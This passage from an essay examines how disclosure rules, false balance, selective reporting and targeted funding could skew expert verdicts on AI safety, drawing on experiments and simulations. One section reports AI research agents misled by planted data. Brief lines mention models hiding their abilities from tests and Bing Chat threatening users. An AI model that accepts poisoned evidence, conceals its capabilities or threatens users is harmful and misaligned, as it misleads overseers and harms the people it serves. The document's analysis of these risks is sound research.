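The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not escape their conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first repeated that situation with 97 pairs of people and a grid of dots that only the adviser could see in full. Advisers earned more if the listener overestimated the number of filled dots. Disclosure backfired again. On average, the advice was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 dots too high without it.

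A second experiment let new advisers refuse the conflict of interest and take a reward for accuracy instead. When they did not have to disclose a conflict, 63% chose the conflicted reward, compared with 33% when they did. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, found the same pattern. In that experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but the listeners learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

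The timing of a disclosure rule may therefore matter more than its wording. A member who has already consulted for the developer for three years cannot undo the conflict when a safety panel hands out its forms. Experts who knew before taking such work that any future panel would publish it could still turn the money down. Knowing this in advance would also deter experts from working for campaigns to stop the system, if the rule covered campaigns as well as companies.

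Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that disclosure rules can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition helps only if the clients want the truth. The clients in the experiment wanted to know what a jar of coins was worth, whereas many factories in Gujarat wanted a clean report, so competition gave their auditors a reason to be lenient. An AI developer choosing a certifier would be in the same position as those factories.

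Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point is a good one for AI panels, where a biased member will usually be sincere. The coin experiment is also unrealistic, because its advisers were anonymous and earned money directly from a stranger's mistake, while a panel member signs a public verdict in front of colleagues who can check the reasoning.

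### A few dissenters in front of an audience

Somebody who wants to create doubt about a verdict may only need to put one dissenter next to one member of the majority, without changing any expert's mind. Critics of journalism call this *false balance* when it makes a lopsided question look evenly contested.

Derek Koehler tested whether accurate numbers protect readers from false balance in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All participants saw a complete count of the experts on a panel who took each side of a question. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. These readers thought the experts agreed less overall, and they were worse at telling questions with a strong consensus from those without one. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on questions where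 nearly all of them did.

Suppose an AI safety panel votes eight to one and publishes a page of reasoning from each side. Koehler's result suggests that many readers would think the panel more divided than the vote shows, even with the count printed at the top. The Canadian tobacco reports that printed minority opinions from industry members may have had this effect. The dissenter could help a developer if the other eight thought the system dangerous, or help a rival if they thought it safe.

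Hiding the dissent would be a poor remedy, because the lone dissenter may be right and a panel that suppresses its minority is manufacturing a consensus. The panel could instead publish the minority's argument in full and explain which parts the majority had considered and why the majority disagreed. Koehler did not test this format, so it might not work.

In *Neutralizing Misinformation through Inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested "inoculation", which means explaining a misleading technique to people before they encounter it. In one experiment, Americans read a news article that gave a climate contrarian as much space as mainstream climate scientists. The article lowered their estimates of how many climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, particularly among supporters of free markets. In another experiment, people read text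 from the 1998 Oregon climate petition. Supporters of free markets became less willing to accept that people cause global warming, while people less supportive of free markets became more willing.

The warnings largely neutralised these effects. In the petition experiment, the warning described the general technique of using fake experts and illustrated it with an old cigarette advertisement, without mentioning the petition. In the news article experiment, telling people about the scientific consensus beforehand also helped.

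These experiments measured opinions soon after people had read the warning, so they reveal little about how long the protection lasts. A bigger problem for AI is that Cook and his colleagues already knew which side most experts were on. If nobody has surveyed experts about a new AI system, a warning about fake experts could lead people to ignore an honest minority. An interested party might even issue the warning. Before any warning, someone would have to decide who counts as qualified and survey them carefully.

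### Showing only the better sample

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) studies researchers who report accurately but choose where to look. The experiment, run in Montreal, used two bins of 50 balls. Each bin was all red or all blue, with equal chances, and a project was worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. One player, the researcher, opened one bin and earned money only if another player, the evaluator, accepted the project. The evaluator saw the colour of the balls in the open bin, then either accepted the project or kept a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points.

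In half of the rounds, the researcher could look into one bin before choosing which to open. Researchers then followed the obvious strategy 84% of the time, opening the bin they had seen if it was red and the other bin if it was blue.

Looking first makes red less informative. If the researcher picks a bin blindly and it is red, the project is worth 75 points on average, because the other bin is as likely to be red as blue. If the researcher always follows the strategy, evaluators see red three times out of four instead of half the time, and the average value of a project after red falls to 67 points. An evaluator with a sure payment of 70 points should therefore accept after seeing red if the researcher picked blindly, but refuse if the researcher followed the strategy.

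Evaluators hardly made this adjustment. Those with a sure payment of 70 accepted 51% of the time after seeing red when the researcher had chosen blindly and 46% when the researcher had looked first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a computer that always followed the strategy replaced the human researcher, acceptance was 65% after a blind choice and 46% after an informed one. This suggests that people discount selected evidence more when they are sure it was selected.

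Looking first raised the researchers' average chance of acceptance from 59% to 65% when the evaluator's sure payment was 40, and from 29% to 34% when it was 70. Evaluators with the 70-point payment averaged 68.4 points, slightly less than the 70 they could have had by always refusing. Evaluators with lower sure payments did better when the researcher looked first, because the choice of bin also gave them useful information.

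The experiment was small, with 18 pairs of people and another 18 evaluators facing the computer. Evaluators also lost few points by making mistakes. The human researchers sometimes departed from the strategy, so the project was worth about 69 points on average after a red bin, and an evaluator who gave up 70 points for it lost only about one. People might think harder about a decision on a dangerous AI system. On the other hand, the evaluators knew the rules exactly, while a safety panel may not know that a developer privately ran two sets of tests before choosing which to submit.

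### AI research agents and planted data

Experts increasingly use AI agents to find and analyse data, and somebody could try to mislead the agents instead of the experts. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) found in *Distributed Denial of Science* that planted data led widely used agents to false conclusions about half the time, and that the agents rarely noticed. The deception worked equally well for denying a real effect and for exaggerating it, so it could make a dangerous AI system look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

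Telling the agents to behave like careful scientists helped, but some still accepted the false findings. When the agents also had to check where the data came from and whether other evidence agreed with it, none presented a planted finding as sound. A safety panel that used AI to review evidence could require the same checks. The experiment tested models from earlier in 2026, so newer ones may do better or worse. The agents also worked alone, and a subject expert might have caught some of the errors.

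### From students and auditors to senior scientists

The Gujarat result is the most likely of these to apply to AI evaluators, because the auditors were professionals doing their usual work and their reports could get a factory closed. But the engineers could check a report by returning to the same drain a week or two later and measuring the same chemical. A second team can likewise repeat a standard test on an AI model if the developer hasn't changed the model, but it has no such way to check a judgement about whether the tests would reveal a model that was hiding its abilities. Random checks would therefore do more to keep evaluators honest about their measurements than about their interpretations.

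Senior scientists also have reputations to lose, unlike students in an experiment. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits where a few well-known firms dominate, but add that recent American history shows it is not enough without oversight. Expertise is not complete protection either. Cain cites a study in which changing a house's listing price strongly affected professional estate agents' valuations, although the agents were supposed to judge the house by its size, condition and location. A panel that starts from the developer's risk estimate might not adjust it enough.

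The false-balance experiments are a poor guide to how panel members would judge evidence, since members can question each other and read the underlying work. They are more relevant to a verdict's audience, because most legislators, journalists and customers will know about as much about AI evaluation as Koehler's readers knew about the topics they read about. A campaign could therefore discredit a sound verdict even if the panel had done its work properly.

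Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman for checking inspectors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. A regulator could test AI evaluators this way by giving them several copies of a model, some with a deliberately inserted fault, and deciding at random whether the developer, a rival or a neutral fund paid for each evaluation. The results would show whether evaluators tended towards false clearance, by missing faults, or false blocks, by raising alarms about clean copies. The regulator could insert only the kinds of fault it already knew about, so an evaluator might pass every check and still miss a new kind.

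## Models of how true studies can add up to a false picture

Random repeat checks, like those in Gujarat, catch auditors who invent measurements, but not people who pass on honest studies and leave out the ones that point the other way. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with computer simulations in which idealised scientists run experiments, share results and gradually form opinions. The programmer knows the truth and can run the simulation with and without an interested party, which no historian can do. Because the scientists are artificial, a simulation shows what can happen under certain assumptions, not how often it does.

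### Passing on only the unfavourable results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, asked whether the tobacco companies' methods could have misled even policy makers who reasoned well. In their simulation, scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that option A, the old one, succeeds half of the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. Every round then has four steps:

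1. Each scientist tries the option they currently favour a fixed number of times. Scientists who favour A learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are in contact with, and everyone updates their confidence.
3. Policy makers, who run no tests, update on the results of the scientists they follow. They start out sceptical, less than 50% confident in B.
4. A propagandist who can see every scientist's results sends the policy makers all the studies in which B succeeded less than half of the time, and nothing else.

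The rounds continue until every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better or all of them have given up on it. Weatherall and colleagues excluded the runs in which the scientists gave up on B, because they wanted to know what policy makers believe when scientists reach the right answer.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, so that 25% confidence becomes odds of 1 to 3. For the claim that B is better, the rule is:

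new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Each success multiplies the odds of B by about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A policy maker who is 25% confident in B drops to 18% after seeing a study with four successes and six failures, but would have risen to 33% after one with six successes and four failures. The policy makers apply this rule perfectly, and their only mistake is to treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample.

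The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance, without fraud or carelessness, and small studies often do. If B really succeeds 55% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 26% of ten-trial studies, about 13% of 100-trial studies, and less than 0.1% of 1,000-trial studies.

Suppose that 20 scientists are all testing B in studies of ten trials. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist a policy maker follows adds a margin of one success per round. But about five of the 20 studies will show four or fewer successes, and these average three more failures than successes. By forwarding them, the propagandist adds a margin of about 16 failures. The policy maker has to follow at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average. Larger studies change this dramatically:

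| Trials in each study | Chance that B succeeds in less than half | Scientists, out of 20, a policy maker must follow to move towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | 1 |

Like the main version of the simulation, this calculation counts a study twice if the policy maker receives it from both its author and the propagandist. A policy maker who counted each study once would need to follow only nine scientists when studies have ten trials. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without duplicates and found the same pattern, though the propagandist was less effective.

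The simulations used 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 trials per study, and success rates for B from 51% to 70%. Each policy maker followed between one and all of the scientists. Over a wide range of these settings, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that A was. The propagandist was least effective when studies were large, when B was much better than A, and when policy makers followed many scientists.

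Adding scientists often made matters worse, because a busy official may still follow only five of them, while each extra scientist gives the propagandist more chance results to choose from. In the ten-trial example, the five scientists the official follows report, on average, five more successes than failures per round. The results the propagandist selects contain about 16 more failures than successes when there are 20 scientists, and about 40 more when there are 50.

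Long debates can also help the propagandist. Earlier simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists who share less information take longer to agree but are often more reliable, because a chance run of misleading results in one place doesn't sway everyone at once. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers' confidence as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. If the propagandist pulls harder, each further round of debate leaves policy makers worse informed, and if the scientists do, more time helps. A panel that asks for another year of research should therefore know who will choose what it reads during that year.

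A propagandist with money can also run studies and publish only the unfavourable ones. Each study can be conducted honestly, and the propagandist misleads most effectively by making the studies tiny. Someone who can afford 1,000 trials could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, so that B appears never to work. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish. Adding independent scientists always helps against this method, because the propagandist no longer draws on their results. Weatherall and colleagues still think that forwarding other people's studies is often the better strategy for the propagandist, because it is cheap, carries little risk of exposure, and works particularly well when many scientists are studying a difficult question.

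Someone with no stake in the answer can produce a milder version of the same effect. In another simulation, a journalist who wants to be fair gives policy makers one study for B and one against it each round. The policy makers still reach the truth, because the favourable studies are slightly stronger on average, but much more slowly. With ten-trial studies, each pair adds a net margin of about half a success, compared with two successes for a pair picked at random. Unlike Koehler's readers, who misjudged expert agreement after seeing one comment from each side, these simulated policy makers make no psychological error.

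Weatherall and colleagues recommend paying for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before publishing. This would address errors due to chance. But a large study that uses a misleading method will still give the wrong answer, and its size will make that answer more convincing.

### Funding scientists whose methods already suit

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how a funder can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. Its example is antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors widely prescribed them in the 1980s, believing they would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

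Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test the drugs before the companies got involved. Bernard Lown of Harvard had suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might save lives, but he warned in 1979 that the drugs could also endanger lives. His group counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks. The drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

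Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry. But researchers with company money could publish more, so they wrote the textbooks, organised the conferences and sat on the FDA's advisory panels. Their quick test became standard, even among researchers no company paid. Holman and Bruner call this *industrial selection*. They argue that it requires only scientists who use different methods, a profession that rewards productivity, and a funder free to choose which scientists to support.

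They tested the idea in a simulation of 20 scientists, where the success rate is 50% without treatment and 45% with the drug. Each scientist's method makes these rates look somewhat higher or lower than they are. Scientists also differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials per round. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, most likely a productive one. The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points. Those scientists then influence their colleagues more and train more newcomers.

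Even modest funding made the simulated scientists much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nothing to select, so its money had no effect. Diversity of methods normally helps a field find its mistakes, but here it let the company choose which methods to fund. The simulated scientists never considered who was paying them, so the bias cannot have come from gratitude or greed.

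### Why independent money can make matters worse

In Holman and Bruner's model, adding public funding, the usual remedy for industry funding, made the scientific community less reliable. A public agency supported every scientist who ran more than 75 trials per round. The agency was unbiased, but it rewarded productivity that the company had already paid for.

In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists start with 50 to 100 trials per round, all equally likely, so half of those without company money pass the agency's threshold. If the company gives its chosen scientists 20 extra trials, the 90% of them who started above 55 pass. The agency therefore funds the company's choices nearly twice as often as other scientists. When Holman and Bruner had the agency ignore trials that the company had paid for, public money made the community substantially more reliable.

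That restriction is harder to apply in practice, because an agency must know who has taken company money, and disclosures are often incomplete. The agency would also have to disregard some good work, which applicants would resent. A public fund for AI evaluators therefore can't be recommended on the basis of its independence alone. If the fund chose evaluators by how many tests they had published, it could strengthen whichever group a developer or a campaign had funded first.

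The company in Holman and Bruner's model also has an unrealistic advantage, because it knows exactly how much each scientist's method favours the drug. In later simulations, the funder started without this knowledge and learned by trial and error. It backed some of 100 scientists each round and became more likely to renew those whose results suited it. It still pulled the community to the wrong conclusion when methods varied enough, but it had to keep trying scientists at random, because a funder that committed after a few lucky results could miss better choices.

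Adding a second funder that gave out money at random weakened the effect, and methods had to differ more before the biased funder could prevail. In real research lotteries, reviewers usually remove poor proposals before lots are drawn among the rest. Running a lottery doesn't require knowing who has industry ties, which makes it easier than Holman and Bruner's restriction. The simulation did not include the drawbacks of a lottery, such as passing over an outstanding proposal.

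A funder can select topics as well as methods. *Industrial distraction* (Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share accurate, often excellent research that misleads people about what causes a harm. For example, tobacco companies supported research on causes of disease other than smoking, including Wilhelm Hueper's convincing work linking asbestos to lung cancer.

### Scientists who never change their minds

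Both mechanisms assume that the scientists follow the evidence. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) describes an earlier simulation that includes one who does not. This agent keeps producing results that lean towards the wrong answer, whatever anyone else finds, and the honest scientists treat those results like any others. One such agent was enough to stop the community from ever settling on the truth.

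Holman and Bruner's most interesting remedy is to let scientists choose whom to trust. Scientists can compare a colleague's results with everyone else's and stop listening to that colleague if the results are too unlikely. This works better when studies are large, because chance can then explain less of the difference. It also works better when scientists are in contact with many others.

But an honest scientist with a better method would look just as unusual. In 1980, a cardiologist who counted deaths might have stood out in a field that measured heartbeats. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. A panel could examine a scientist's methods because the results are unusual, but it should be slow to treat unusual results as proof of bias.

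The arithmetic is the same whether the biased agent is a paid consultant or a sincere believer. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Influence and seepage* that a minority resistant to evidence can affect what both the public and scientists believe.

### A file of AI safety tests

Selective sharing could mislead a safety panel even if no one bribes its members. Suppose an AI system already on the market gives in to half of a standard set of attempts to manipulate it. A panel must decide whether a new system is safer, giving in 45% of the time, or less safe, giving in 55% of the time. The new system is in fact less safe. Twenty teams each make ten attempts, and about five teams will, by chance, see it give in four times or fewer. The developer submits only those five reports, in which the system gave in to 17 of 50 attempts.

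A panel that began with even odds and treated the five reports as all the evidence would put the odds at about 25 to 1 that the new system is safer. Suppose it then learns that 20 teams ran the test, and that it did not see the other 15 reports because each recorded five or more failures. Without reading any of those reports, the panel would now put the odds at about 16 to 1 that the new system is less safe.

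A rival could do the same to a safe system. If the new system gives in only 45% of the time, about five teams in 20 will record six or more failures by luck, and the rival or a campaign could forward only those results. Neither would need access to the developer's private tests if the 20 teams had published their results. To protect itself in both cases, the panel needs a list of every test anyone started, preferably drawn up by the testers before they knew the results.

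Technology companies seldom provide such a list. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) discuss a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. They could find no published research by Facebook on measures that had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the first measure the company tried or the first that appeared to work. They suspect the latter, but only the company's records could confirm it.

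They also found that research on Meta's platforms used different statistical standards for benefits and harms. Researchers in one internal study of well-being counted a benefit if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. A collaboration on the 2020 election found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, but the researchers corrected this figure to 7.6% to account for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but a panel that received both studies might not notice that the benefit was held to a looser standard than the harm.

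Chance may matter less in AI than in medicine, because a computer can repeat many safety tests thousands of times. Tests that need human volunteers, such as those measuring whether a system helps amateurs plan an attack, will stay smaller. The choice of method is a problem at any sample size. One laboratory might question an AI system as an ordinary customer would, with all its safeguards on. Another might remove the safeguards and give specialists a week to extract something dangerous. Suppose the first gets harmful answers 2% of the time and the second 60% of the time. Each could repeat its own test 10,000 times and get almost the same figure as before, leaving the gap between them in place.

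A developer that funded only the first kind of laboratory would make false clearance more likely, while a rival or donor that funded only the second would make a false block more likely. Either could find researchers who sincerely prefer the method it favors. As the funded laboratories grew, they would train more of the next evaluators, who might come to see that method as the standard way to test an AI system. An official who later surveyed the field would find real agreement, and asking the experts about their motives would reveal nothing wrong.

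Selective funding can also make a field more accurate, as when the usual tests miss a real danger and a donor backs only laboratories that look for it. The antiarrhythmic case suggests that it is better to ask whether a method measures what the verdict is about than to ask who paid. Patients wanted to stay alive, so counting deaths was the right test and regular heartbeats were a poor substitute. For an AI system, the answer depends on the stated use. Tests with the safeguards on may suit a customer-service system that only its developer can run, but they would be inadequate for an open-weight system, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove the safeguards.

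### Which assumptions matter, and how to check them

Selective sharing works so well in the simulation because the policy makers never suspect the propagandist. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science: Can Economics Help?*, model a reader who expects selection. A researcher privately tests a treatment at two sites and reports only the better result. In their simplest case, the best possible result from one site picked at random would lead the reader to expect an average effect of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that result might be the better of two, the reader would expect only about 0.71.

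A reader who needed 0.73 would accept the first result and reject the second, so the researcher's freedom to choose would hurt both the reader and the researcher. Likewise, a panel that rightly distrusts developers' files might refuse a safe system whose developer could not prove that the file was complete.

Real readers seem to fall between these extremes. *What You See Is All There Is* reports an experiment in which people estimated the average of six numbers after seeing a selection of them, and a substantial share ignored the numbers they had not seen. In other experiments, people corrected for selection in a simple problem when they knew the exact rule, but not when the rule was vague. This fits the coloured-bin experiment, where people discounted selected evidence more once they were sure that someone had selected it. Telling a panel exactly how many other tests a developer ran will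 probably help it more than a general warning that there may have been others.

The simulated policy makers also read studies one at a time and never see a review that combines them. A good review would undo much of the propagandist's work, but only if the reviewers could find the unpublished studies. Oostrom's finding that including unpublished drug trials shrank the sponsorship gap is evidence that such selection happens in practice. To measure it in AI, an auditor could compare a developer's complete internal test records with what it published or submitted. If the developer was selecting by result, the tests it left out would be less favourable than the rest. The auditor could also compare a campaign's reports with the public studies it had to choose from.

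Industrial selection depends on newcomers copying productive scientists and on nobody abandoning a bad method, but real scientists sometimes do. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the antiarrhythmic drugs, although by then doctors had been prescribing them for years. In AI research, grant records would allow the before-and-after comparison that the medical studies lacked. A funding lottery would give a cleaner answer, because anyone could compare how many evaluators the winning and losing laboratories trained and which methods those evaluators used.

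## Charges that doubt or alarm about AI is manufactured

People who argue about AI now regularly accuse one another of manufacturing opinion. Some say AI companies cast doubt on the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Others say companies or wealthy donors manufactured the alarm. A safety panel would draw its members from the AI field and read its research, so a distortion on either side could affect a verdict long before anyone tried to influence a vote.

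The evidence for such charges varies in strength. A funding tie shows only that a sponsor paid someone. The evidence is stronger if people with the tie reach different conclusions from similar people without it, and stronger still if an internal record shows the sponsor planning to create doubt or alarm. The tobacco companies' critics eventually had all three kinds of evidence.

### Company money and doubt about AI's dangers

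Scepticism about advanced AI is older than today's AI companies. The field lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s because of inflated promises, and many computer scientists became wary of grand predictions. As late as 2018, people who doubted that AI would ever far surpass humans mostly made their case in journals and articles, and nobody was running advertising campaigns for them. A company that wanted to spread doubt could have helped these honest sceptics reach more people, much as the drug company does in Holman and Bruner's model, without having to invent any doubt itself.

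Casper and colleagues worry that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" could serve this purpose. Developers hold much of the evidence about harm and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. If lawmakers want strong evidence before they make companies disclose anything, they may never get it, a problem that Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol also created.

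Such arguments have influenced decisions. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI poses beyond those of ordinary computers.

The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised did not list the company affiliations of five of its authors. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. New AI rules might affect all of these businesses. However, the article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though it gave regulators no particular role in them. Someone who simply wanted to keep the public uninformed is unlikely to have asked for more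 monitoring.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how many academics receive money from technology companies. They checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Possible share funded |
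|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 39–71% |

In the last column, the first figure counts all the unknown cases as unfunded, and the second counts them as funded. Abdalla and Abdalla's figure for the ethics group, 58%, leaves the unknown cases out. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a popular article comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, cites a higher figure from the same study, saying that 97% of the ethics group had at some point taken the companies' money or worked for them. That is 32 of the 33 professors whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, and it includes internships and doctoral funding. If none of the other 16 professors had such ties, the share among all 49 in the group would be 65%.

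Even the low estimates show these ties were common. But among professors with known funding, the companies had supported 58% of the ethics group, the same share as of AI researchers in general. That is what one would expect if they were funding AI research as a whole rather than singling out likely critics. The count is also six years old and did not cover what the professors concluded.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022, reports that other researchers cite company-funded papers more often. This could make the companies' interests more prominent in the field, but citation counts can't show whether a paper plays down a danger.

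### Topics and conclusions

Research on social media provides the best evidence that technology money is associated with a different kind of study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules. Readers could have found a tie in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

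Articles about people sharing misinformation had more industry ties than average, and articles about how platforms work had fewer. A company might well prefer research on users' mistakes to research that could reveal faults in its product. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed anyone's interests or had supported people whose interests already suited them. They also compared the articles' topics but not their findings, so the study does not show whether industry ties are associated with different conclusions about social media, as Barnes and Bero found for passive smoking.

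Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. With help from an OpenAI model, they sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left ethics and bias to academics. But only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as medical errors, persuasion or misinformation. Academics may want to study these problems but lack the data, since the companies keep the records of how people use their products.

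Nobody seems to have published the more direct test, which would compare what company-funded and independent researchers conclude about the same AI risk.

### What businesses tell regulators

A company can also influence officials by overwhelming them with technical material, which scholars call *information capture*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in comments sent to American federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. After excluding short and mass-produced comments, it uses AI models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

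Businesses cited relatively few sources, so they did not overwhelm readers with citations. A business comment of average length cited about four sources, while universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many at the same length. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. A group of 38 organisations of various kinds, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

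Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They add that citing so little evidence is inconsistent with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Both points are fair, but the study covers businesses of every kind, so it can't show how the few leading AI developers behave. It also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material. And a company could cast doubt by telling an agency that the science is unsettled without citing anything, and under this method it would count as a comment with little evidence.

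### Alarm as a company strategy

Some critics think that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy by manufacturing alarm about their products instead of doubt about the harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. According to Kayser-Bril, none of them kept to it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the voluntary rules that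 companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The sequence suggests a connection, but politicians also had other reasons to want lighter rules. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan. He thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the message worked and kept using it. He also mentions a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, in which the companies' experts called the evidence too weak to blame them. A technology company could therefore use doubt about present harms and alarm about future ones at the same time, so the two opposed charges could both be true.

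The largest technology companies did not behave as if alarm about AI served their interests. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that it was overhyped, and in 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

That opposition counts against the charge that companies spread fear to get strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It counts less against Kayser-Bril's version, in which companies spread fear because they want to regulate themselves. Anthropic is a better candidate for the first version, since Amodei has called for binding rules while his company is ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political groups backed by Meta,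 OpenAI and allies of President Trump say AI safety campaigners promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic answers that it wants more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

Some leaders also warned about AI before they had a product to protect. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success, he said he did not expect everyone to go extinct. If the early warning had been a sales technique, he would have had more reason to repeat it once he had something to sell. But the warning was not entirely disinterested, because a new laboratory promising to develop AI safely could use the danger to attract donors and staff.

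Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported a statement by Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Because Coxon was publicly criticising an employer, the statement is good evidence that many insiders are sincere, though they could still overestimate or underestimate the risk.

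### Alarm as a donor project

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the charge and the replies to it. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity.

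The charge is more convincing about experts' careers than about public opinion. According to the Inquirer, donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. This produced trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. As in Holman and Bruner's model, such support can make worry about AI more common among experts without changing anyone's mind. Agreement among ten specialists whose careers began with the same donor's grants would therefore give the public weaker evidence than agreement among ten with separate backgrounds.

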